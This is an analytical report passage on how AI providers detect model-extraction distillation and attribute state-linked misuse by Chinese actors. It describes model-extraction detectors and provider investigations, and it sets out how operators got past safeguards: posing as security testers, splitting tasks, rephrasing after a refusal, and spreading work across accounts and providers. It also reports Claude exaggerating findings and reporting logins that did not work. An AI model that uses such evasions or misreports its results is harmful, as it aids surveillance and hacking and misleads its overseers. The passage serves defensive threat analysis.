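Anthropic says it tries to link proxy accounts to a specific organisation so that it can act against them together instead of one at a time. It can also require identification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts whose holders don't provide it. In the invented example, asking the 14,450 flagged customers for identification would harm them much less than banning them, but some fraudulent accounts would pass the check by using other people's identification with their help.

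Moonshot made its accounts harder to link by using several types of account and several routes to Claude. Linking accounts can also lead a provider to the wrong party, because a shared payment card or server may identify only the reseller.

### Research on copying from query patterns

Researchers studied model copying long before the Chinese campaigns. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues showed that someone could copy a machine-learning model by repeatedly querying it through an API and training a substitute on the answers. PRADA, a 2019 detector, flagged clients whose queries had an unusual distribution. SEAT, from 2021, flagged clients that sent suspiciously similar queries. Researchers usually tested such detectors on accounts that were either entirely innocent or entirely devoted to copying, which is an easier task than a provider faces with a reseller.

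*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) divides extraction attacks into attempts to copy a model's abilities, recover its training data or steal its prompts. It concludes that current defences have critical limitations and calls for ones that adapt to attackers while keeping the model useful.

A newer detector tests a batch of requests together, whichever accounts they come from. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, designed it to work in three steps:

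1. Software turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. It compares a batch of 1,500 incoming requests with samples of past requests from ordinary users, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
3. It raises an alarm if the discrepancy is larger than 95% of the discrepancies between pairs of ordinary samples.

The squared MMD is the average similarity between requests in the incoming batch, plus the average similarity between requests in the ordinary sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups contain the same mix of requests, these averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. It rises when the incoming requests resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary traffic. The provider can set the threshold using only ordinary requests, without examples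 of the attack.

The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairings of copying requests with normal ones, using four known methods of copying. They also adapted older detectors to the same set-up. The table gives the percentage of batches that three of them flagged:

| Copying requests in the batch | MMD | SEAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 18.9% |
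| 10% | 93.7% | 64.5% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 93.2% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

Another method, based on the Mahalanobis distance, outperformed MMD at the 5% level, catching 70.5% of the batches, but it also raised false alarms on 14.2% of innocent ones. MMD's main advantage is its low false-alarm rate. With MMD, a provider handling 100 million requests a day (another invented figure) would test about 67,000 batches and get roughly 200 false alarms, which a team of analysts could probably review.

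The weaker result at 5%, or 75 requests per batch, matters more for a large provider, because a campaign spread through all of its traffic would usually make up a much smaller share. The detector would be most useful after the provider had narrowed its search to a group of linked accounts.

The copying requests in the test data were also easier to detect than those in some real campaigns. They came from Wikipedia text, question templates and systematic exploration of medical topics. The customer questions that Moonshot forwarded would look much like ordinary traffic, because only their route to Claude was unusual.

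### Human investigation

Anthropic's investigators get leads from its detection tools, its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*. They then review the activity to work out what the user was doing and how. They may find that a suspicious account is harmless, or that it is part of something much larger, as with the virologists' platform.

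Investigators can also search by the user's institution. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harmful use. This kind of search can find work that a classifier would allow, but someone still has to judge each project and may misread research they don't fully understand.

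To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic's Clio, a system the company described in December 2024, lets analysts look for patterns without reading individual conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups below a minimum size. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that produced search-engine spam from similarly structured prompts, although no single conversation broke its rules. The minimum group size protects privacy, but it could also hide a small operation.

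Anthropic's largest published study of misuse, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), suggests that investigators should look at how a user's requests fit together. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts, and the team chose those with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

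Each account's risk score, from 0 to 100, was the sum of its scores for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The scores were added because multiplying them would have given zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim.

Some traditional warning signs were weak. A user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had one of 0.27. Whether the user worked through the chat service, the API or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, made no significant difference. The best marker was lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

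GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the group behind an espionage campaign it reported in November 2025, received the maximum score of 100. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack largely by itself, which a count of dangerous techniques would not have shown.

The study can't show how well any of these signals would detect misuse, because it covers only accounts that Anthropic had already caught and has no comparison group of legitimate security testers, who also practise lateral movement. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

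### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have disclosed

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks in February 2026. OpenAI sent a letter to the House committee on competition with China, and Google published a threat report. Google said such attacks had increased over the previous year. One that it described involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. At its peak rate, Alibaba sent Claude that many queries in about 50 minutes. Each company chooses which cases to publish, so this difference isn't evidence that Gemini attracted less copying or that Google was worse at detecting it.

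In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extract large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. Microsoft was then OpenAI's main cloud supplier, so the case suggests that a cloud company can sometimes notice copying of a model it did not develop. Anthropic also received help from other companies, some of which had seen the same users on their own platforms.

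What each company must detect also depends on its access rules. OpenAI and Google accept some Chinese-owned customers, so they need to distinguish a subsidiary's normal work from an attempt to copy the model. Anthropic can close an account on evidence of Chinese ownership alone. This makes its task easier when it knows who the customer is, but it also gives excluded customers more reason to hide their ownership.

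### What detection misses

Under zero data retention, a classifier can still check a request as it passes through, but Anthropic can't search past requests for a distillation template it discovers later. Payment records and timing may still link the accounts.

When users reach a model through a cloud platform or other intermediary, each company holds only part of the evidence. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that some third-party services automatically obscure information about their users. They also say that Chinese companies spread their work over several providers and platforms so that no one company can detect all of it. The agencies recommend that providers, cloud companies and intermediaries compare what they see.

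Zhipu split a single project in this way, using another US company's leading model to solve hacking exercises and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. The other company could see a user solving security puzzles, as many students do, while Anthropic could see a user grading the answers.

A user can also divide a project into harmless-looking requests to one model. Anthropic describes a Russian procurement manager who asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and prepare tender documents. Each task was routine, but together they formed a scheme to get around European export controls. The manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described this purpose. A more careful user would have left the purpose out, and Anthropic would have had much less evidence of the scheme.

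Providers don't know how many unauthorised users they miss. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. This estimate presumably covers only the distillation Anthropic can observe. If some distillers have moved to accounts it hasn't identified, the true reduction is smaller.

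A provider could estimate its miss rate by secretly buying access from resellers and checking how many of the resellers' accounts its systems flag. This should be feasible, since academic researchers have already bought access from dozens of resellers. But the sample would leave out private networks that an AI company runs only for itself, which may be the hardest to find.

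## How providers attribute accounts to Chinese organisations, and the state-linked cases

To attribute an account to a state, a provider has to work out who is using the account, which organisation that person works for, and whether the organisation acts for a government. Each step needs its own evidence, and providers often complete only one or two. That can be enough to close an account, but publicly accusing a government requires more. For example, Anthropic banned a user who was designing an anti-torpedo system because the user was in China and doing weapons work, although it could not tell exactly who the user was.

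### From an account to a government

Investigators usually start with technical clues. A proxy can disguise an IP address, but users make mistakes, such as logging in once without the proxy or running two projects from the same server. Request metadata can be more specific. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it had used metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of requests with the company's public product plans. Timing is supporting evidence at best, because Chinese AI companies launch competing models so often that a burst of requests before one company's launch may also precede a rival's.

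Providers often learn more about who a user works for from the content of the work than from the connection. People paste in internal documents, ask for a report in their office's template, or mention their job. One user who compiled dossiers on religious leaders told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. But users also lie or boast. The person behind the anti-torpedo work posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector, and a team of Russian freelancers claimed that their defence ministry funded them, which Anthropic could not verify.

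Language and working hours can help narrow down a user's location. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that drafted emails to US state officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China instead of the traditional ones common in Hong Kong, and they were mostly active during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably originated in China but did not name an organisation behind them.

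Other companies may also have seen the people behind an account. Google has an unusual advantage in identifying them because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on those investigations and on activity in Gemini. With both sources, Google can sometimes match an account to a hacking group it already knows.

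Providers usually infer an organisation's link to a government from the work its users do. A user who can query a government surveillance database almost certainly works for the government or one of its suppliers. Work that only matches the government's priorities is weaker evidence, since a nationalist volunteer or a company hoping for a contract might choose the same targets.

Small doubts at each step of an attribution add up. In an invented example, an investigator is 90% sure that a group of accounts belongs to a particular engineer, 90% sure that the engineer works for a particular contractor, and 80% sure that the contractor did the work for a ministry. The chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%.

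### What the confidence levels mean

Anthropic labels some of its attributions high, medium or low confidence without defining the terms. They come from intelligence work, and US intelligence agencies have explained in public assessments roughly how they use them:

- **High confidence** means that good information, often from several sources, supports the judgement. It can still be wrong.
- **Medium confidence**, which the agencies call moderate, means that the information is credible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for high confidence.
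- **Low confidence** means that the information is fragmentary or of doubtful reliability.

These confidence levels describe the strength of the evidence, while words such as "likely" describe the odds. Each level applies to a particular claim, not to a whole case. In the case it calls GTG-14022, Anthropic had high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same user, but only medium confidence that the user was a government contractor. In GTG-14010, its low confidence was about whether the user was a contractor for Chinese state security or part of the agency itself.

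For most of its Chinese cases outside distillation, Anthropic gives no level for who was responsible:

| Case | Activity | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Hacking, about 30 targets | Chinese state-sponsored group | High, in the announcement; none in the full report |
| GTG-10007 | Hacking, about 50 targets | Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha; no state sponsor named | None |
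| GTG-17001 | Anti-torpedo system | Someone associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer | None |
| GTG-17002 | Software for suppressing air defences | Defence researcher with links to military research institutions | None |
| GTG-17003 | Research on directed-energy weapons | Defence intelligence writer in China; no organisation named | None |
| GTG-14010 | Surveillance and recruitment of Uyghurs in Syria | Contractor for state security | Low |
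| GTG-14020 | Dossiers on religious figures | Government-aligned intelligence operation | None |
| GTG-14021 | "Stability maintenance" | Users linked to city-level police and state security | None |
| GTG-14022 | Monitoring of public opinion | Contractor for government clients | Medium |

### Espionage: GTG-1002 and GTG-10007

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping its activity. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded.

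Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as when to move from reconnaissance to a break-in and which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The group mostly used widely available security tools, so Claude's main contribution was the labour of running them against several targets at once and sorting through the results.

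Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got its help by claiming to work for security firms testing defences, and by giving it tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings, reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic's full report calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group but doesn't explain how the company reached that conclusion. It does contain some indirect clues, namely that the group was well resourced, chose targets that would interest an intelligence service, and apparently handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

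These clues look weaker now than they did in 2025. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do work that used to take a skilled team. Anthropic also called the 2025 campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, which is more cautious than the original wording.

GTG-10007 illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic describes it as an espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in the province. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* at one point describes the group as two undergraduates, but Anthropic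 doesn't say they worked alone.

The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's systems, and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also used Claude around the clock to search security products for unknown flaws, and one line of research found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen AI agents ran on a schedule to collect public material, including US military contract notices, for summaries in the style of intelligence reports. Anthropic doesn't mention any refusals by Claude.

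Anthropic names no state sponsor for GTG-10007, but says the material the group collected matched state intelligence priorities. The finished summaries went to a distribution portal, which suggests that someone was reading them. However, the operators used AI to target organisations worldwide while doing their own hands-on hacking only against victims in China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence team. The evidence fits students building a portfolio, or a small group hoping to sell its work to the government, about as well as it fits a state operation.

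### Criticism of the GTG-1002 report

Several security researchers were sceptical of the GTG-1002 report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. Without these traces, outsiders could not check whether the group had attacked them or compare the group with known Chinese ones. He also argued that existing defences should detect the common tools the group used. Dan Tentler of Phobos Group, a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much out of a model that often refuses or frustrates ordinary users.

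Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open models out of existence. Meta also had an interest, since it released open models.

Anthropic first announced that the attack made thousands of requests per second, but soon corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The original figure overstated the speed at least a hundredfold, but the correction doesn't affect the estimate of how much work Claude did.

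Beaumont's objection still applies to GTG-1002. In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for a Russian espionage group and several criminal groups, so outsiders can test some of its newer findings, but it published none for GTG-10007. Tentler's doubt is harder to sustain now that Google Threat Intelligence Group has described a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents to probe a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google's account supports the claim that hackers can delegate much of their work to AI, but not the claim that the Chinese state sponsored GTG-1002.

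Chinese officials responded much as they do to other hacking allegations, saying that China opposes hacking and that accusations should rest on evidence. The demand for evidence is reasonable here, because Anthropic's full report contains so little about who was responsible.

### Military work: GTG-17001 to GTG-17003

In the anti-torpedo case, GTG-17001, the user mostly used Claude to work on documents. Claude drafted a specification for the system that aims and times the weapon, and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. It also played a hostile expert reviewer, and the user revised the proposal in response to its criticism. Claude wrote parts of the control software and compared the design with public information about American systems. Anthropic thinks Claude helped mainly by speeding up the drafting and review.

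Anthropic believes that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to sell the system to the navy. The documents support this, since they were written in Chinese to win a Chinese manufacturer's approval. Anthropic published no evidence that the navy requested or received the proposal.

GTG-17002 has the clearest military link of the three. The user built about 16 software modules for electronic warfare, which uses radio signals to detect, jam or deceive an opponent's radar and communications. The software estimated how well jamming would work and ranked air defences by which to suppress first. The user relied on Claude for everything from the underlying calculations to the user interface, through 12 versions. Midway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, air-defence batteries and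 major air bases.

According to Anthropic, account metadata and flagged content linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Anthropic doesn't say whether the user worked for the academy, had a contract with it or took part in a joint project. Military researchers simulate many wars that never happen, so the user's wish to simulate the Taiwan scenario isn't evidence of a decision to attack.

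The user also connected the software to a model on an internal network. If that model was good enough, the software could have kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

In GTG-17003, the user gathered public information on directed-energy weapons, mainly high-power microwave weapons for use against drone swarms. Claude helped identify a component and its likely supplier, trace who owned the suppliers, and write a 23-page report for senior leaders. It also drafted requests for public records from a foreign military office. The user claimed to edit an internal defence intelligence publication and lead a team of three.

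Anthropic describes the user's methods as "state-grade", citing the formal analysis, the ranking of sources and the detailed reports. But Claude can produce this kind of work for anyone who asks, so the methods are weak evidence that the user worked for a state. The user's description of the job and the reports' intended readers is stronger evidence, if true.

Anthropic doesn't report that Claude refused any request in these three cases. It says the users in its weapons-development cases, including GTG-17001 and GTG-17002, spread their work over many sessions to hide its purpose.

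### Surveillance and "stability maintenance"

In GTG-14022, the user told Claude to act as a senior public opinion analyst for the Chinese government. Claude processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, scored them for political sensitivity and turned them into briefings for officials. It also replaced terms such as "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities". The briefings treated dissidents, ethnic minorities, student activists and human rights groups as threats to political stability. Anthropic does not report any refusals.

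Some of the briefings recommended action that only a government could take, which is good evidence that the user expected officials to read them. It is less clear why Anthropic thinks the user was a contractor rather than an official. Its medium confidence seems about right.

"Stability maintenance" is the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. GTG-14021 covers three users who did this kind of work:

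- A user whom Anthropic believes belonged to a city's cyber police unit used Claude Code to monitor online opinion, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors.
- A user at a police academy asked for a weekly report on potential troublemakers. Claude refused at first. After the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", with measures that included coercive questioning and close monitoring.
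- A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents and organisations abroad. It asked for details of overseas events, including the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote a manual on using AI for this work.

Database access and internal reports are strong evidence that these users worked with the security services. The evidence linking the users to one another is weaker. In two of the cases, they connected through the same commercial VPN server, which many unrelated customers might also have used.

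Anthropic admits that its safeguards were inconsistent. The police academy user overcame a refusal, and Anthropic found another case in which Claude complied across many sessions without intervention.

In GTG-14020, Claude helped compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The dossiers listed scandals and other possible sources of leverage, and the user also collected floor plans of religious buildings. Anthropic believes Claude took the place of a team of analysts. Its evidence includes official report templates and the remark about working as an information security officer.

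The user in GTG-14010 tried to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur units in the country's army. The user didn't speak Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised on how to keep the conversation going. It also helped identify people who might be vulnerable because they had money problems or family in Xinjiang. Claude declined several requests, including for help with covert interrogation and creating fake personas on a large scale, but it assisted with much of the operation.

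Anthropic judged that one of the customer requests Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude probably came from someone affiliated with the PLA. The user had uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites, and asked whether one person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic doesn't explain its assessment, but if it relied mainly on the camera locations, the user could also have been an employee of a private security company.

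### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have found

OpenAI and Microsoft published their first joint findings in February 2024. They had closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated hacking groups, including two Chinese ones that Microsoft calls Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon. The Chinese groups had used OpenAI's models to research companies, translate technical papers, fix code and write text that could be used for phishing. OpenAI judged that its models offered only limited help beyond what was already available. Microsoft already tracked both groups through their earlier hacking, so the attribution did not depend on ChatGPT accounts alone.

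OpenAI's later disclosures cover a wider range of users. In 2025 it removed accounts tied to APT5 and APT15, two Chinese hacking groups that had researched US satellite technology and worked on software, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) adds a group of Chinese-language accounts that sought help with phishing and malware. IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI also found people linked to Chinese government entities who wanted to use ChatGPT to monitor social media on a large scale. One proposal was for a system to track the travel of people the authorities classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

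OpenAI's best-supported case, from February 2026, involved someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

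OpenAI could check parts of this story against public evidence. Investigators found a hashtag from the status report on several platforms, often on accounts created in late October. The user also described a website that published dissidents' personal information under an unusual name. The same name was on the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a Chinese influence campaign. Meta had attributed that campaign to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

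The user said the operation had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, but these claims are harder to verify. An official writing to superiors has reason to exaggerate, and the posts OpenAI found attracted almost no attention. The YouTube videos, for example, had single-digit view counts.

In June 2026 OpenAI reported two more groups of accounts, both probably from China. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes the first to a social media team, probably at a private company that worked for provincial governments. The team posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. It used ChatGPT to write comments and edit images, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a prominent dissident known as Teacher Li.

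The second group attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Its users used the vocabulary of Chinese public security, but OpenAI could not establish where they worked. When they asked for a system to monitor people online, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data without explaining how to collect it.

The "stability maintenance" users on Claude also targeted Li's X account, among other targets. Two providers saw Chinese users pursue the same dissident, which makes each company's report more believable. The overlap doesn't show that the users worked together, because Li is an obvious target for anyone in China's security services.

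Google's findings mostly concern hacking groups it had already named. It often describes them as "PRC-nexus", which indicates a tie to the People's Republic of China without specifying who directs them. In late 2025, the Chinese group TEMP.Hex used Gemini and other AI tools to gather information on specific people, including some in Pakistan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. The group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign, although Google saw no direct link between the research and the targeting.

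Another group, APT31, asked Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert. At the time, Google had not seen state hackers gain any breakthrough capability from AI, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing heavier use. APT27 had used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably managed a network for hiding where its attacks came from.

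### How far outsiders can trust the attributions

Proxy resellers mix their customers' requests, so a provider could attribute one customer's work to another. If a military researcher and the Shenzhen engineer shared a reseller's account, for example, the provider might count the engineer's software problem as military work. Attribution is more reliable when the same documents, templates or project files recur across many sessions, because they link the requests to one user even if the accounts change. Many of the surveillance and weapons cases have this continuity.

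A user could also plant false clues, such as prompts in Chinese or an invented employer. This seems unlikely in the long surveillance cases, where the users would have had to fake months of routine office work. It would be easier in a short hacking campaign.

Outsiders usually can't see the conversations, metadata or account records, so they have to rely on the provider's summary. Anthropic, for example, calls the same GTG-14021 user a police academy student in one passage and a police academic in another, a small discrepancy that readers can't resolve. Providers have privacy and security reasons for withholding logs, but they could let an independent reviewer examine them.

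Providers can also benefit from what they publish. A report that Chinese spies chose Claude makes the model sound powerful and supports Anthropic's case for strict controls on Chinese access. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in linking opposition to them with a foreign influence campaign. To its credit, OpenAI said that the campaign exploited existing public concerns and that it had found no evidence of the campaign spreading beyond the accounts that ran it.

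Other facts make deliberate distortion less likely. The reports contain embarrassing admissions, including that Claude helped to single out private citizens for police control. Anthropic has also accused parties other than America's rivals. It attributed one influence operation to United Arab Emirates officials with high confidence, and linked a surveillance platform to an Israeli-Singaporean company. However, none of its published cases involves a US government agency. Anthropic scrutinises users in countries where it doesn't offer Claude especially closely, so the number of Chinese cases is a poor guide to China's share of all misuse.

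## Distillation by Chinese AI companies and the evidence of a state role

Distillation by AI companies is the largest Chinese use of Claude, by volume, that Anthropic has reported. Its September 2026 report covers about 190 million exchanges, more than ten times the total it gave in February. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, but there is much less public evidence on whether the Chinese government had any part in them.

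### How exchanges become training data

Suppose a Chinese company wants to use Claude, the teacher, to make its own model, the student, better at repairing software. The simplest approach is to train the student to imitate Claude's repairs. The company sends Claude thousands of faulty programs and saves each program with Claude's repair, if the repair works. It then trains the student to predict these repairs one token at a time. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the student's weights slightly to make the token Claude used more probable. With enough varied examples, the student also gets better at repairing programs that Claude never saw.

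Researchers originally used "distillation" to mean training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the teacher might give "Canberra" 96% and "Sydney" 3%. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that API customers can't do this with leading models because providers don't reveal all the probabilities. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what they do instead.

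Some Chinese researchers have openly described distilling US models. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The paper is among more than 300 Chinese documents Reuters reviewed for a report that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

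Claude can also write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Claude supplies a faulty program and automatic checks, and the student model tries to fix the program, perhaps dozens of times. The training software runs the checks and makes the successful approaches more likely. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it may find a fix that Claude would not have tried. But the company needs chips to generate those attempts, and Lambert says generating them takes up most of the computing in this kind of training.

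Automatic checks don't work well for a legal memo or a summary. For these, the company can send the student model's answers to Claude with a list of criteria and use Claude's scores as the reward. Anthropic found DeepSeek giving Claude such grading tasks. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used the scores in a live training run, because DeepSeek spread its access over so many accounts. A company can also use a strong model to sort and clean its training data, as Zhipu did with reasoning it had already collected from Claude.

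A reasoning trace is often more useful to a distiller than the answer alone, because the student model can learn the method as well as the result. Anthropic says that some labs, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, obtained traces it had meant to withhold. This could matter in court. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that trade secret law does not seem to cover mass distillation, since distillers receive the same kind of output as any legitimate user. It said the case would be different if distillers could get the full non-public reasoning. LawAI saw no evidence of that at the time, but Anthropic's September report has since provided some.

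### The campaigns in numbers

The table shows the campaigns for which Anthropic has published a total. All the figures are minimums.

| Company | Reported | Period | Exchanges | What the company collected or sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Not given | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Not given | 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
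| MiniMax | February 2026 | Not given | 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | May to July 2026 | 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | May to July 2026 | 23 million | Answers to its own customers' requests, reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | Answers to its own customers' requests, reasoning |
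| Zhipu | September 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | Reasoning, cleaning and grading of data |
| Xiaomi | September 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | New answers to its customers' past requests |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the September total. Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. DeepSeek's growth is the most striking. At its July rate of more than 860,000 exchanges a day, it would have matched its February total in just over four hours. Better detection may explain part of the increase, since Anthropic had been building new tools to find this traffic.

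The number of exchanges can overstate how many new training examples a company obtained. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean material the company already had. Coding software also often resends the earlier conversation with each new request, so one long session can produce hundreds of overlapping exchanges. But the table leaves out material that companies got without sending requests themselves, such as the transcripts SenseTime bought.

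It also covers only Claude. OpenAI told Congress in a February 2026 letter that it had seen evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other US labs, including by new and disguised methods, according to Defense One (2026). That same month, Anthropic reported only 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek, so DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models at the time. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, which would be the smallest entry in the table.

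### Customers' requests forwarded to Claude

Real customers' questions are useful to a distiller because they show what people want from a model. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customer requests to Claude, which gave them a ready supply of such questions. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

DeepSeek looked for signs that a request came from coding software such as OpenCode or Anthropic's Claude Code, which developers can connect to models from different companies. It tagged those requests and sent some of them to Claude Opus. A programmer who had chosen DeepSeek inside Claude Code could therefore have received Claude's answer without knowing it.

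Xiaomi's customers apparently got their answers from Xiaomi's own model, MiMo. The company saved their sessions and later replayed them through Claude to see how Claude would respond. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to collect sessions to replay, because most of the replays began just as the extended trial was ending. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but companies also commonly use free trials to attract developers to a new model.

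Private data reached Anthropic without the customers' knowledge. It included the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Many had used the Chinese models through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. In Xiaomi's case, Anthropic found no indication that the data of people in the US was exposed.

Some of the most sensitive material came from Chinese state bodies and companies. The surveillance archive uploaded to Moonshot's Kimi by someone probably affiliated with the PLA included footage filmed outside institutes of a state-owned electronics group. The engineers working for a city police bureau were building a tool that used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records. An engineer at a large state-owned enterprise revealed internal code and working login details from several major Chinese companies.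 An employee of a technology company exposed the specifications and goals of its flagship AI programme.

One of DeepSeek's users was handling data from a Russian government agency linked to the defence ministry. The forwarded requests contained working login details for a Russian government database.

The forwarding gave Anthropic information that the Chinese and Russian governments would presumably have wanted to keep from an American company. It also helps explain why Anthropic knows so much about these campaigns.

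### What the US government alleges

The White House made its main accusation on 23 April 2026, in National Science and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil US frontier models, according to Asia Times. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions).

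Kratsios's memo named no companies, and its term "foreign entities" could mean private companies or government agencies. A State Department cable asked diplomats to raise the issue with other governments and, according to TechRadar, mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The fullest official account is the joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI released on 8 September 2026, which WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) lists as AA26-251A. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024:

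| Company | Period | US models | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
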